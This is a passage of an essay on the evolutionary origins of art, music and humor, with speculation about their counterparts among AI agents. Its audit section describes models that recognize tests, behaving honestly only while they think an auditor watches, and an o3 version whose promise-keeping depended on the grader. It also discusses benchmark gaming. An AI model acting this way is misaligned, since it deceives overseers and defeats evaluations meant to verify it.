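Miller argues that human art evolved for the same purpose as the bower. He points out that people in every known culture make and enjoy art, although it takes time, energy and skill. In 1897, the art theorist Ernst Grosse found this puzzling, because he thought natural selection should long ago have replaced artistic peoples with more practical ones. Grosse's reasoning is close to Bostrom's argument about hobbies, applied to the past. Miller answers that art was worth the effort because it attracted partners, and he has explained humor in the same way.

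Miller thinks skilled behavior should be an especially good indicator of quality because so many things can disrupt it. A brain depends on a very large number of genes, and a harmful mutation in any of them might make a person's carving or painting slightly worse, so art would make small genetic differences visible.

Miller predicts that artistic ability varies a lot between people, is at least moderately heritable and correlates with intelligence. These predictions are weak tests because they would also hold for many abilities that have nothing to do with courtship. A more direct test is whether artists are better at attracting mates or have more children.

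### Artists, twins and woodcarvers

Nettle and Clegg (2005), in *Schizotypy, creativity and mating success in humans*, surveyed 425 British adults, including many artists and poets. Among both men and women, those who described themselves as serious or professional artists or poets had more sexual partners than hobbyists and people who made no art. The link remained when the researchers controlled for impulsiveness, which is also common among artists. But the serious and professional artists had no more children than the others. Contraception makes the number of children a poor guide to reproductive success in prehistory, but the number of partners is also an imperfect measure, since someone may have many partners because their relationships don't last.

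Clegg, Nettle and Miell (2011) found a different pattern in a later survey of 236 visual artists, *Status and mating success amongst visual artists*. More successful artists had more partners than less successful ones among men, but not among women. The 2023 review *The sexual selection of creativity* treats such findings as support for Miller, but acknowledges that they may be only associations.

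The largest test is *Did sexual selection shape human music?* (Mosing, Verweij and colleagues, 2014), which studied 10,975 Swedish twins aged 27 to 54. The twins took tests of how well they could distinguish pitches, melodies and rhythms, and answered questions about their achievements as musicians. Comparing identical with fraternal twins let the researchers estimate the influence of genes. Musical aptitude was moderately heritable, at 38 percent in men and 51 percent in women, and was associated with higher intelligence and faster reactions. So far this fits Miller's theory, although only the link between aptitude and intelligence in men was clearly due to shared genes.

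The predictions about mating mostly failed. Men who had achieved more in music had slightly more children, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation. Pacific Standard's *Musicians May Not Have Better Sex Lives After All* reports that the other links were either not significant or the opposite of what was predicted. People with more musical aptitude, for instance, tended to have sex for the first time at a later age. A sample of almost 11,000 people should reveal even a weak link, whereas Sharpe's study of 45 meerkats could have missed a modest benefit of play. Mosing and colleagues suggest that musicians may attract better partners rather than more of them, because musical skill could be a sign of discipline and conscientiousness.

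People may also believe they are more attracted to artists than they really are. Wassiliwizky, Wontorra and Ullén (2023), in *How being perceived to be an artist boosts feelings of attraction*, showed 80 people two pictures each of 190 strangers, about a month apart. One picture showed only the face, and the other also showed signs of the person's occupation, such as a harp or a waiter's uniform. The wider picture generally raised attractiveness ratings, but it raised musicians' ratings about 1.2 points less than non-artists' on a 100-point scale. This difference is tiny, but opposite to what Darwin's theory predicts. Yet when asked directly at the end, the raters said that artists were more attractive than other people. Painters and other visual artists did gain more than non-artists in how interesting they seemed and in how much the raters wanted to meet them.

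Some newer experiments favor Darwin, according to *How music-induced emotions affect sexual attraction*. In one that Wassiliwizky and colleagues describe, people found faces more attractive after hearing short piano pieces. But this could be because music affects the listener's mood, no matter who is playing.

All of these studies took place in modern Western countries. Sorokowski, Kowal and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the art as adaptation hypothesis through artistic practice and reproductive success*, studied the Asmat and Kamoro peoples in Papua, who are famous for their woodcarving and have large families. Only men carve, and any man who is willing and has basic skills can learn. The researchers interviewed 231 men. The 101 carvers had an average of 4.45 children, and the others had 3.64.

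After a simple adjustment for age, carvers still had about 0.6 more children. But men have few additional children after about 40, and when the researchers allowed for this, the difference fell to about 0.5 and was no longer statistically significant. It disappeared when they also adjusted for conscientiousness, creativity and hand coordination.

Carving may still bring an advantage of its own. If women choose carvers because carving reveals that a man is creative and hardworking, adjusting for those qualities would hide the effect that Miller predicts. The data fit both this account and the simpler one that creative, hardworking men have more children and happen to carve. Comparing good carvers with bad ones might help to separate the two, but the team did not measure the quality of the carvings.

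### Prestige instead of good genes

Mendoza Straffon agrees that art is a signal but doubts that it advertises good genes. Unlike peacocks and bowerbirds, men usually help raise their children, so a woman has reason to choose a partner for what he can provide. In many societies, parents arrange marriages and care more about hard work and a good family than about looks. Mendoza Straffon also notes that Clegg and colleagues' survey measured artistic success, so it may show that status, rather than creativity, attracts people.

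Mendoza Straffon prefers an explanation based on the work of Thorstein Veblen, an economist who described conspicuous consumption in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). Veblen observed that the upper classes spend heavily on goods and pastimes, including art, to display their status. Mendoza Straffon argues that art likewise brings prestige to those who make it, own it or can talk about it. She suggests that art began with personal ornaments, which showed people's identity to potential allies and strangers. These ornaments could have helped people cooperate and avoid fights. Attracting partners would be only one of art's uses.

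If art displays prestige, owning it might be more attractive than making it. Sorokowski, Luty and colleagues (2024), in *The Collector Hypothesis*, asked 180 Asmat and Kamoro people about two imaginary men of the same age who each owned many carvings. One had carved them himself, and the other had acquired them. Of the 76 women, 55 said they would rather marry the collector, and 65 thought he had higher status. Of the 104 men, 101 thought the collector would be more successful with women, but only 54 thought he would have more children.

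This counts against the idea that women value carvings mainly as proof of the carver's skill, since they would then prefer the carver. But the women made only one hypothetical choice, and a man who can acquire many carvings is presumably rich, so they may have been choosing wealth, roughly as Veblen would expect.

Prestige currently explains more of the evidence than good genes do. But it is harder to refute, because prestige could bring partners, allies or safety, so almost any benefit of art would support the explanation. Music may have a different origin from carving, either as a means of bonding or as a by-product of other abilities.

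### Bostrom's three doubts

Bostrom doubts that display would preserve art and humor, partly because many of nature's extravagant displays serve to attract mates, and uploads and AI agents would not need mates. This is a serious problem for Miller's account but less so for Mendoza Straffon's, because agents that don't mate would still need allies and customers, who can't easily judge the agents' quality.

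Bostrom's suggestion that audits could replace display applies to both accounts. He notes that professional lenders already rely more on bank statements and certificates of ownership than on designer suits and Rolex watches. Like a display, an audit has to be hard to fake, but it can cost an honest client much less. If art mainly displays wealth, software agents could replace it with a verified account balance.

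Bostrom's remaining doubt is that the displays that survive might be worthless. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people in the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed enormous amounts of property. Bostrom also lists gang violence and the pursuit of fashion as displays that few people would want to preserve for their own sake. The worked example doesn't rule out worthless displays, because it specifies only the resources a unit of display uses up, so two units could be a song or a pile of burned blankets.

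If two displays are equally hard to fake, observers may prefer the one that also benefits them, such as a feast or a public building. But competition gives them no reason to prefer a display because the performer enjoys it.

### Can audits replace display among AI systems?

Today's AI systems offer an early test of Bostrom's prediction about audits. A peahen has to judge each male separately, but an auditor who tests one copy of a model has in effect tested every identical copy. If a million copies share one audit, the cost per copy is almost nothing. A digital certificate can then confirm that a customer is using the audited version.

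Buyers already compare AI models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. These scores are useful only if a weak model can't easily get a good one. But a developer can raise a model's score by training it on the test questions, or on very similar ones, without making it much better at anything else. In the worked example, a weak agent benefits from doing this whenever it costs less than 6.

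An audit can tolerate some errors. If a weak agent's chance of passing is below 1 in 12, the attempt isn't worth the fee of 0.5. Suppose instead that half of all agents are weak, every agent takes the audit, all the strong ones pass, and so does a share q of the weak ones. An agent that passes is then strong with probability 1/(1 + q). If observers reduce its reward in proportion, a strong agent gains

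6/(1 + q) − 0.5

If q is below one third, this is more than the 4 it gains from display. If the audit passes more weak agents than that, strong agents do better by returning to display.

Models that recognize tests create a further problem, mainly for audits of character, because a dishonest model can behave honestly for as long as it thinks an auditor is watching. The late version of OpenAI's o3 that tended to keep or break its promise depending on what it had learned about the grader might well pass an honesty test that it recognized. Tests of ability are less affected, because a weak model can't solve a hard problem just by knowing that it's being tested, although a strong model could hide its ability.

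Inspecting a model's weights could reveal what its behavior conceals, and Bostrom has such direct inspection in mind. But a large model has billions of weights or more, and researchers can explain only part of what they do. Rivals also have good reason to refuse inspection, since anyone who obtains the weights can copy the model. If a strong agent counts the risk of theft as a loss of more than 1.5, it loses more than 2 in total from the audit, and display again becomes the better option. An independent auditor could reduce the risk by reporting only the result, but both sides would have to trust the auditor.

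Public feats can therefore show an AI system's ability when its weights are secret. When a company publishes a system's proof of a famous open problem, mathematicians can check it without seeing the weights. A system that can't find such a proof can't easily fake one, although outsiders may not know how much computing power or human help the company used. The proof also adds to knowledge, so the display is worth having, but it doesn't show whether the system is honest.

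AI can also make old displays less reliable. In 2001, Miller wrote that people were much better at producing art than any AI program. Image generators now let someone who can't draw produce a polished picture in seconds. If such a tool cuts the effort a weak agent needs per unit of display from 3 to 1, the same as a strong agent's, viewers can't tell the two apart by any amount of display. They would have to look for evidence of skill elsewhere, perhaps in live performance.

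### How choice could revive ornament

Tim Tyler, who defended boredom in his exchange with Yudkowsky, argues in a video essay that mate choice is an early case of selection guided by preferences. A peahen choosing a mate is deciding which traits will spread. Tyler expects intelligent agents to set the criteria of selection much more often in the future. Those agents could favor traits that have no other use.

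Preferences can also exaggerate a trait far beyond the point where it is informative. If females prefer long tails, their sons tend to inherit long tails and their daughters tend to inherit the preference, so both can increase together. Biologists call this runaway sexual selection. Something similar could happen in AI development if one family of models both wrote answers and judged them. A slight preference for some stylistic flourish could then grow stronger as the flourish became more common in the answers. The goblins in ChatGPT's answers began with a reward that happened to favor mentions of creatures, but there is no evidence of a runaway process in that case.

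Tyler considers this a danger. He notes that mate choice often has the most influence on isolated islands without predators, where birds can survive with extravagant plumage until a predator arrives. He thinks humanity is now in a similar position, with abundant resources and no predators in sight, and he compares its spending on games and pornography to the plumage.

In Bostrom's scenario, competition is too intense for such an island of ornament to last, because it would affect the agents that choose as well as those that display. A company that paid extra for a charming supplier would lose ground to one that hired the cheapest supplier that passed an audit. Ornament could still survive if the choosers were free from that pressure, as people would be if they kept enough wealth to buy what they like.

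## The Northern Aché: music and dance as bonding or by-product

The Swedish twin study gave little support to the idea that music evolved to attract mates. Music may instead have evolved because it strengthens bonds within a group, or it may be a by-product of abilities that evolved for other reasons. The Northern Aché of Paraguay, who don't dance and don't sing to their babies, are an unusual test of both ideas.

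The Northern Aché number about 800, according to HealthDay's *Researchers Say Dance and Lullabies Are Learned, Not Hardwired* (2025). The anthropologist Kim Hill, who speaks their language, spent 122 months with them between 1977 and 2020. Singh and Hill (2025) report in *Loss of dance and infant-directed song among the Northern Aché* that in that time he never saw anyone dance or heard anyone sing to an infant. His coauthor, the anthropologist Manvir Singh, had helped produce the earlier evidence that both practices are universal.

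*This Indigenous Group Doesn't Sing to Babies or Dance* (Tarita, 2025) reports that Hill and his colleagues spent thousands of hours tracking what women and infants did, so they were less likely than a visitor to miss a private habit such as singing to babies. Aché parents calm a fussy baby with playful speech, funny faces and tickling. Singh thinks they would presumably find lullabies useful too.

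The Northern Aché do have music. Adults sing alone, except when singing hymns that missionaries brought. Men sing more than women, usually about hunting, and alternate short wordless melodies with improvised lyrics. Women sing mostly about dead relatives, mixing melody with weeping. Nautilus' *This Plaintive Song Is From a Land Without Lullabies* (2025) prints translations of two songs from 1978. In one, a man recalls the tapirs and peccaries he has killed and praises his brother. In the other, a woman mourns her father and sings that she no longer hears his axe.

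### How a people can lose dance

The ancestors of the Northern Aché probably danced. The Southern Aché, who separated from the Northern Aché in the early nineteenth century according to Newser's *Universal Human Behaviors Vanish With Cultural Trauma*, still dance together and play flutes. Genetic evidence suggests that the Northern Aché may be related to earlier farming peoples whose other descendants have both dance and lullabies. The Northern Aché have also lost farming, shamanism and the ability to make fire, so they keep embers burning. But the Southern Aché have had more contact with outsiders and could have learned some of their dances from neighbors.

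Singh and Hill think the losses followed sharp falls in population, which left traces in Aché genes. Dance may instead have disappeared when the Aché moved to reservations. DOBES, an archive of endangered languages, records that deforestation, epidemics and attacks by colonists forced the Aché to move between 1959 and 1978. Puberty ceremonies and hunting magic vanished in that period. Lullabies seem less likely to have disappeared that late, because everyone over 18 when Hill arrived had been born before the moves began. If they had, many of those adults would have heard lullabies as children and then stopped singing them within a few years.

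A population crash can easily wipe out specialist knowledge. If one adult in ten can make fire and only ten adults survive, there is a 35 percent chance that none of them can do it. Lullabies are harder to lose this way, because if nine adults in ten sing them, the chance that none of the ten survivors does is one in ten billion. So lullabies must have faded more slowly, or something made people stop singing them. Families hiding from attackers might have kept quiet, which would be similar to the pressure on Hawaii's crickets, but Aché hunters went on singing.

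Small populations of birds that learn their songs can lose song variety even while song remains useful. *Conserving avian vocal culture* reports that male Albert's lyrebirds in small patches of rainforest tend to imitate fewer species than males in large patches. They learn most of their imitations from other lyrebirds, so the likely cause is a shortage of tutors. When conservationists moved some North Island saddlebacks, which are New Zealand songbirds, to island refuges, the birds' songs became simpler.

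Unlike the silent crickets, the Northern Aché have probably kept the capacity they no longer use, and their children could presumably learn to dance. Better conditions are enough to bring back play in squirrel monkeys, but dancing will return only if someone reinvents it or teaches it. So a group can lose an art without any selection against it.

### Three explanations of music

Before the Aché report, dance songs and lullabies were among the strongest candidates for human universals. *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding* (Savage, Loui and colleagues, 2021) summarizes a survey that used written accounts of 60 societies to test whether singing is associated with 20 activities around the world. Two methods of searching the accounts both supported 14 of the links, including those with dance and infant care. Only one method supported the link with group bonding, partly because the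 survey's categories fitted group bonding poorly. Singh and Hill add that listeners who know nothing about a culture recognize its dance songs and lullabies more easily than its love songs.

Surveys like this can miss rare exceptions. If one society in 100 had no lullabies, a random sample of 60 would contain no such society about 55 percent of the time.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 1997 that music is a by-product with no biological use. He called it "auditory cheesecake" and argued that it gives pleasure by stimulating abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as language.

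Savage and colleagues argue that music evolved because it bonds people in larger groups than grooming can. If each bond took ten minutes of grooming a day, an ape in a group of 20 would need just over three hours to groom everyone else, and an ape in a group of 150 would need almost 25. An hour of singing can include the whole group at once. A steady beat and a fixed set of pitches make each singer predictable to the others, which lets many people join in. Successful prediction is rewarding, and the singers come to associate the reward with their companions.

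In this theory, people may have invented simple forms of music first, and selection then favored those who were better at it or enjoyed it more, much as dairy farming favored adults who could digest milk.

In a companion paper, *Origins of music in credible signaling*, Samuel Mehr and colleagues argue that music provides evidence of facts that others have reason to doubt. A group that performs well together shows rivals and possible allies that its members cooperate. A parent who sings to a baby shows that they are paying attention to it. In their view, group music "signals existing social cohesion that was obtained by other means".

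### What the Aché mean for each theory

None of these theories predicts a people like the Northern Aché. The by-product view is the easiest to reconcile with the loss, since it implies that nothing important depended on dance. But if lullabies appeal to tastes people already have, parents should find them easy to reinvent, and Hill saw no sign of this in 43 years.

Savage and colleagues predict that small, egalitarian societies will have the most music in which everyone takes part. The Northern Aché are a small hunter-gatherer people who have no such music, although one exception can't refute a prediction about averages. The theory also implies that a group without shared music will have weaker bonds unless it has some other way to build them. In ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025), Hill says that the Aché's main concerns are family and friends,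 which doesn't suggest weak bonds. Comparing how well people cooperate in Northern and Southern Aché communities would be more informative.

The Aché evidence also weakens one argument for the bonding theory. Savage and colleagues reason that music probably serves a more fundamental need than technologies that only some societies have. We now know that only some societies have dance and lullabies, though this is not true of singing. But people can lose an invention and keep the biology that evolved around it. Savage and colleagues compare music to fire, which led to adaptations for eating cooked food. The Northern Aché can no longer make fire but still have those adaptations. Singh likewise says his findings do not rule out inherited adaptations for dancing or responding to lullabies.

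If music is a credible signal, the Northern Aché should have had uses for it, because they had enemies to deter and babies to reassure. A very small group might do better to hide than to advertise its strength, which could explain the lack of dance. Close physical contact might make lullabies unnecessary, since a baby in its mother's arms already has some evidence of her attention. But *Music production and its role in coalition signaling during foraging contexts* found that women among the BaYaka, who forage in Central Africa, were more likely to sing when they were carrying a baby than when someone else in the party had it.

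### Objections to the bonding theory

In 2017, Mehr and Max Krasnow challenged bonding theories by asking, "Why not just be cohesive without music?" Pinker had similarly complained that even if dancing relieves tension, nobody had explained why people should be built that way. Savage and colleagues answer that beat, repetition and harmony make it easier to predict what other people will do and join in. This explains why music helps people act together, but it is less clear why acting together should make them loyal.

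They also argue that meter and harmony help groups perform but do little for a soloist, so theories based on courtship or lullabies don't explain them. This objection is weaker against Mehr and colleagues, whose theory also covers group displays. Savage and colleagues suggest an experiment to test whether synchrony mainly makes participants feel closer, which would support bonding, or mainly makes the group look stronger, which would support signaling.

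In *Is the MSB hypothesis (music as a coevolved system for social bonding) testable?*, Fritz (2021) objects that the bonding theory is so broad that it will be hard to test. This criticism seems fair, because Savage and colleagues count lullabies, love songs, war music and much solitary listening as forms of bonding. They could count an Aché hunter singing alone about his brother too. They acknowledge that their theory's overlap with rival theories makes it hard to refute.

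### Experiments on moving and singing together

The bonding theory is easier to test in the laboratory. In several experiments, people who had moved in time with others cooperated more in economic games, liked their partners more and were more willing to help them. Savage and colleagues cite meta-analyses from 2016 and 2017 that found such effects overall. But neither could establish whether the effects depend on music or a steady beat, or whether any kind of coordination would produce them.

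Other studies examine whether music and dance bond people by releasing endorphins, the body's own opioids, which dull pain and seem to help primates bond. Measuring endorphins directly is invasive, so researchers usually test how much pain people can bear. Singing and synchronized dancing both raise the pain threshold, but dancing does not do so in people who have taken naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioids. This is reasonable evidence that dancing releases endorphins, though a higher pain threshold does not show that people have bonded.

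In studies of choirs, adults who attended regular singing sessions felt close to each other sooner than adults in other group activities. Members of choirs with more than 80 singers reported larger gains in closeness than members of smaller choirs, as the bonding theory predicts.

Participants may simply expect that moving in step will bring people together, and answer accordingly. In a 2020 paper, Mehr, Adena Schachner (also one of Savage's coauthors) and others argued that such expectations threaten this whole line of research. Savage and colleagues reply that synchrony still had an effect in virtual reality, where researchers could rule out several of these influences. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and feeling warm toward people after a dance is much less than forming a lasting alliance with them.

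Research on infants supports the view that people are born ready for music but not for dance. Nguyen and Novembre (2026), in *Development of auditory and spontaneous movement responses to music over the first postnatal year*, played children's songs and scrambled versions of them to 79 infants aged 3, 6 and 12 months. Even at three months, infants' brains responded more strongly to the real songs. Only the 12-month-olds moved more to the real songs, and no age group moved in time with the beat. Dancing in time therefore develops later, so teaching could play a part, although physical development could explain some of the delay.

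### What could replace bonding among AI agents

Mehr and Krasnow's question applies even more strongly to AI agents because, while apes could not decide to be loyal to 150 others, a designer can train agents to cooperate without giving them anything like dance.

Several tools that need fewer resources could do some of what music and dance do. Dancers use a beat to time their movements, and agents can use a common protocol to determine when to send a message and what it should contain. Savage and colleagues compare a group's songs to passwords, because someone who knows them probably belongs to the group. A cryptographic key identifies members more reliably, since an outsider can learn a song by listening.

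Agents with the same weights also have less need to get to know each other, because each can predict fairly well how the other will respond. But two copies may work for customers with opposing interests, so identical weights don't guarantee loyalty. They may also make the same mistakes, so they would be poor at checking each other's work.

Contracts and monitoring can deter cheating between agents that don't trust each other. Suppose an agent gains 3 by cheating on a transaction and loses 10 if its partner checks that transaction. The agent loses on average by cheating if its partner checks more than 30 percent of transactions. If each check costs 0.5, checking at that rate costs about 0.15 per transaction. A bond that costs 20 to form and makes checks unnecessary would recover its cost after about 133 transactions. If software reduces the cost of a check to 0.05, the bond would take about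 1,333 transactions to recover its cost.

Bonds would have a clearer advantage where partners can't monitor each other or foresee every problem. An agent that cares about its partner might help in an emergency that their contract doesn't cover. Competing companies could therefore want agents with real loyalties, if they were able to verify them. Those loyalties wouldn't have to come from music or anything the agents enjoyed.

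AI agents would also be less likely to lose a practice the way the Aché did, because a copy of an agent doesn't need elders to teach it. But agents that work together might develop customs and keep them only in shared notes. If an operator deleted the notes or replaced the model, the customs could disappear even if they were useful.

### Would designers remove a by-product?

If music is a by-product of language, natural selection may not have been able to remove it without damaging speech. Savage and colleagues note that the brain processes pitch, rhythm and syntax in overlapping ways for music and language. Designers could face the same difficulty with an AI agent, because its network uses many of the same weights for different abilities. The weights that help a language model write song lyrics may also help it translate a poem or notice that a slogan sounds clumsy. The goblins in ChatGPT's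 answers show that a change aimed at one habit can affect others.

Removing such an ability might also save very little. A standard network uses every weight for every answer, so a designer who suppresses songwriting without shrinking the network saves no computation. If pruning reduces running costs by 0.1 percent but makes the agent's other work 0.2 percent less valuable, competition will probably favor the agent that can still write songs.

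A by-product is more likely to disappear when developers start again with a smaller model, which they can train on a large model's answers to the tasks customers pay for. Abilities those answers never use may not carry over, even if nobody tries to remove them. This would be like the Northern Aché's loss of dance, except that the cause would be a narrow set of training examples rather than a small number of survivors.

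Pleasure in music may be easier to remove than musical ability. Savage and colleagues report that people with musical anhedonia, who find music unrewarding, have weaker links between the brain areas for hearing and for reward. They predict that such people will also have weaker social bonds, which would be a useful test of their theory. If an AI system did enjoy music, a designer might be able to break a similar link without changing its songs, and customers who only wanted the songs would have no reason to object.

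## The New Yorker caption contest: what humor is for and whether machines need it

Every week, *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. The editors pick three finalists from thousands of entries, and the public votes for the winner. Psychologists have used the cartoons to measure how funny people are, and AI researchers use the entries and votes to test whether models understand jokes.

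One winning caption, for a cartoon of absurdly large mugs, is a polite request to pass the cow. As Hessel, Marasović and colleagues explain in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022), the reader has to notice the size of the mugs and connect it with a huge amount of cream, perhaps a whole cow's worth. The caption mentions neither mugs nor cream. Another entry, welcoming everyone to Insomniacs Anonymous, also fits the picture but did not reach the final, so fitting the picture isn't enough to make a caption funny.

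### Laughter is older than jokes

Young apes make panting or grunting sounds when they wrestle or someone tickles them. Play fights look much like real ones, so a signal that no harm is meant can stop a play fight from turning serious. If human laughter descends from this signal, it should resemble the laughter of apes, and people should laugh a lot in friendly company even when nobody has told a joke.

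The resemblance between ape and human laughter is fairly well established. *Rhythm and timing in laughter* (De Gregorio, Davila-Ross and Lameira, 2026) analyzed 140 bouts of laughter from 13 apes and four children. It found that laughter during tickling had a regular beat, which it traces back at least 15 million years. The sample included only two gorillas, but other evidence also supports the resemblance. *The Complexity and Phylogenetic Continuity of Laughter and Smiles in Hominids* describes a family tree that researchers built from the sounds young apes and human infants make when tickled. It matched the tree geneticists had already worked out.

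The second prediction also holds up. In the 1990s, the psychologist Robert Provine and his students noted about 1,200 laughs in everyday conversations, and fewer than one in five followed anything like a joke.

But laughter at jokes may have changed a lot since it split off from play. Kamiloğlu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Tickling induces a unique type of spontaneous laughter*, collected 887 spontaneous laughs. Both software and human listeners could distinguish laughter during tickling from laughter at jokes or at other people's misfortunes. Grant-Jacob (2024), in *Evolution of laughter from play*, suggests that laughter spread from tickling to near misses, then to taunts and finally to words, but there is no data for this hypothesis yet. The play theory explains why we laugh better than it explains what makes a joke funny. For example, it doesn't explain why a cow is funnier than a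 jug of cream.

### A reward for catching a mistake

In their 2011 book *Inside Jokes*, Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams argue that the brain constantly guesses what is coming next and has no time to check every guess. An unnoticed false assumption can cause trouble later, so they propose that evolution made it pleasant to discover one. Jokes exploit this pleasure, much as candy exploits a taste for ripe fruit. In the cow caption, the polite request leads us to expect something that fits on a table, and the last word proves that assumption wrong.

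The theory predicts that a joke won't be funny if the listener never made the false assumption or already doubted it. This fits the common experience that giving away the ending ruins a joke. *Survival of the wittiest (not friendliest)* cites evidence that humor engages brain areas involved in detecting and resolving mismatches, which also fits the theory. But any theory based on incongruity would predict as much, and such theories go back at least to Schopenhauer.

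Discovering a mistake often isn't funny, such as when you find out at the airport that your passport has expired. Hurley, Dennett and Adams answer that strong negative feelings block the amusement. This is plausible but makes the theory harder to refute. The theory also barely explains tickling, which makes people laugh without correcting any belief.

### Funny students and their partners

Geoffrey Miller, whose theory of art as courtship display appears above, thinks humor shows off intelligence to potential mates. If so, funnier people should be more intelligent and have more partners. Greengross and Miller tested this in *Humor ability reveals intelligence, predicts mating success, and is higher in males* (2011) by giving 400 students ten minutes to write captions for three cartoons from the contest. Six judges who knew nothing about the writers rated every caption from 1 to 7. Most captions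 were not funny at all, so the researchers counted only each student's best caption for each cartoon.

Students with larger vocabularies wrote funnier captions, with a correlation of 0.38. The correlation between funniness and abstract reasoning was 0.25. Funniness had a much weaker correlation with reported sexual experience, at 0.13 among men and 0.14 among women, and neither figure was statistically significant. When both sexes were analyzed together, humor was a significant predictor of sexual experience but accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation.

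That analysis did not adjust for age. Older men in the sample wrote funnier captions, and they had also had more time to find partners. Adjusting for age with a standard formula lowers the men's correlation from 0.13 to about 0.08, but the women's only to 0.12.

Writing captions alone in a classroom is also very different from flirting. Driebe, Sidari and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive*, filmed 88 men who had 30 seconds to make an experimenter laugh, and showed the videos to women. They also tested 763 people at speed-dating sessions. In both studies, people who seemed funny were more attractive, but people with higher measured intelligence did not seem funnier and were no more attractive.

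This is a serious problem for Miller, because humor can't be a display of intelligence unless the two are related. People may also find others funny partly because they are already attracted to them. Greengross and Miller themselves note that people find good-looking and high-status individuals funnier, which is why they didn't let their judges see the writers.

### A test of shared knowledge

In 2008, the anthropologists Thomas Flamson and H. Clark Barrett compared jokes to encrypted messages. The speaker leaves something unsaid, and only listeners with the right background can fill it in. A laugh shows that a listener has that background, which helps people find others who think as they do.

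Suppose half of the strangers at a party share your background. Strangers who share it laugh at your joke 80 percent of the time, and the rest laugh 20 percent of the time out of politeness. After one laugh, the chance that a stranger shares your background rises from 50 to 80 percent. After laughs at three unrelated jokes, it is about 98 percent. The cow caption would be a poor test of shared background, because nearly everyone knows that cream comes from cows.

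The theory predicts that jokes will work best when they depend on knowledge that only insiders have, and that spelling out this knowledge will spoil them. The caption contest gives some support to the first prediction. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) asked people to pick the caption that belonged to a cartoon from five choices. An expert with long experience of the contest was always right, while 21 other people averaged 53 percent. But this shows only that getting these jokes takes background knowledge, which most theories of humor would accept. Better evidence would be that people who laugh at the same obscure jokes later cooperate more successfully.

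### How well AI models get the joke

Hessel and colleagues turned the contest into three tests for AI. In matching, a model picks the right caption from five, four of which were finalists for other cartoons. In ranking, it picks the better of two captions for the same cartoon. In the third, it explains the joke.

These scores are accuracy percentages. The ranking scores from Hessel and colleagues are based on the captions the crowd preferred, and they gave GPT-4 human-written descriptions of the cartoons instead of the images.

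| | Matching | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20 | 50 |
| **Hessel and colleagues** | | |
| Best models that saw the cartoons | 62.3 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4 | 84.5 | 73.3 |
| Three people | 94.0 | 83.7 |
| **Vural and colleagues** | | |
| OpenAI's o3 | 83.3 | 62.9 |
| Their own 72-billion-parameter model | 69.3 | 76.1 |
| 21 non-experts | 53.0 | 65.6 |
| One expert | 100 | 100 |

Whether models have reached human level depends heavily on which humans take the test. The three people who scored 94 percent at matching included two of the researchers, who presumably knew the contest well. o3 is far ahead of the 21 non-experts at matching and slightly behind them at ranking. It is no longer among the strongest models, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now.

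AI models have quickly become better at explaining the jokes. In the original tests, judges preferred a human explanation to GPT-4's in 68 percent of pairs. In *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025) later listed the facts that a good explanation of each joke must include. In one cartoon, a politician tells woodland animals that he needs their vote because he is a weasel. An explanation must mention that people call politicians weasels and that the word has two meanings in the joke. OpenAI's o3 covered 87.5 percent of such facts. However, the automatic grader was somewhat lenient, and no model scored above 60 percent on the hardest jokes.

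A model may be able to explain a joke but not predict how much people will like it. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, tested whether models could distinguish captions in the crowd's top ten from captions ranked around 1,000th. Telling a model to imagine being a typical voter barely helped. Better descriptions of the cartoons, explanations of the jokes and, above all, training on real votes raised accuracy from 67 to 82.4 percent.

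Ranking captions largely tests whose taste a model has learned. Hessel and colleagues trained one model on captions alone, and it predicted the editors' choices 64.5 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the three people who saw the cartoons. The expert in the later study got everything right on the original ranking test but only 40 percent right when choosing between a caption the crowd had ranked in the 30s and one it had ranked in the 300s. o3 scored 54.6 percent on those pairs, barely better than chance.

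### Whose jokes are funnier?

Writing jokes is harder to score than choosing between them, because somebody has to judge the results. In 2024, Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz had people rate jokes by ChatGPT and by ordinary adults without knowing which were which. ChatGPT outscored 63 to 87 percent of the human writers, depending on the type of joke. In a second study, its satirical headlines were about as funny as real ones from *The Onion*.

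Those ratings measure how much readers enjoy a single written joke, and most of the rivals were amateurs. A writer who beats 87 percent of the entrants in a contest of 6,000 still trails 780 people. Rating jokes one at a time also can't show how often they repeat. In a 2023 experiment, more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's 1,008 jokes were versions of the same 25. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which stand-up comedians often found AI material generic or bland.

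Newer models may well be funnier, but their makers are not the best judges. In Landymore (2026), *Eggheads at Anthropic Said They Used Claude to "Solve" Humor*, a former Anthropic employee recalls colleagues announcing that a specially trained model had solved humor, and says he told them it clearly hadn't.

### What would do the work of humor in a machine?

If laughter began as a signal that a fight is only play, software agents can use a much simpler signal. An agent that tests another's defenses could attach a signed label marking the attack as a drill. The label would have to be hard to forge, but it would work even if neither agent found the drill amusing.

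Catching mistaken assumptions is a more lasting need, since any agent that reasons from incomplete information will make some. Reasoning models already abandon a line of thought that leads nowhere and try another. This ability seems to help with jokes. Narad and colleagues found that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained to reason only on problems in mathematics, science and similar subjects, explained cartoons better than the model it was built from. Its training rewarded correct answers and gave no separate reward for noticing errors.

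A separate reward for catching mistakes could even do harm, because an agent could earn more of it by making mistakes on purpose. People do roughly this when they tell jokes. Hurley, Dennett and Adams could reply that a mind working fast, with no one to mark its answers, needs some immediate incentive to check itself. That is the best case for building something like mirth into a machine, and it resembles the case for giving the short-sighted bird a reward for novelty. But the incentive could be a numerical reward without any amusement.

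Humor might work better as a display of intelligence among AI models than among students. Narad and colleagues ranked models by how well they explained jokes, and the order was nearly the same as on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. The correlation was 0.94, although its p-value implies that it was calculated from only about six models. But the reasoning test already shows this ability more directly than telling jokes would.

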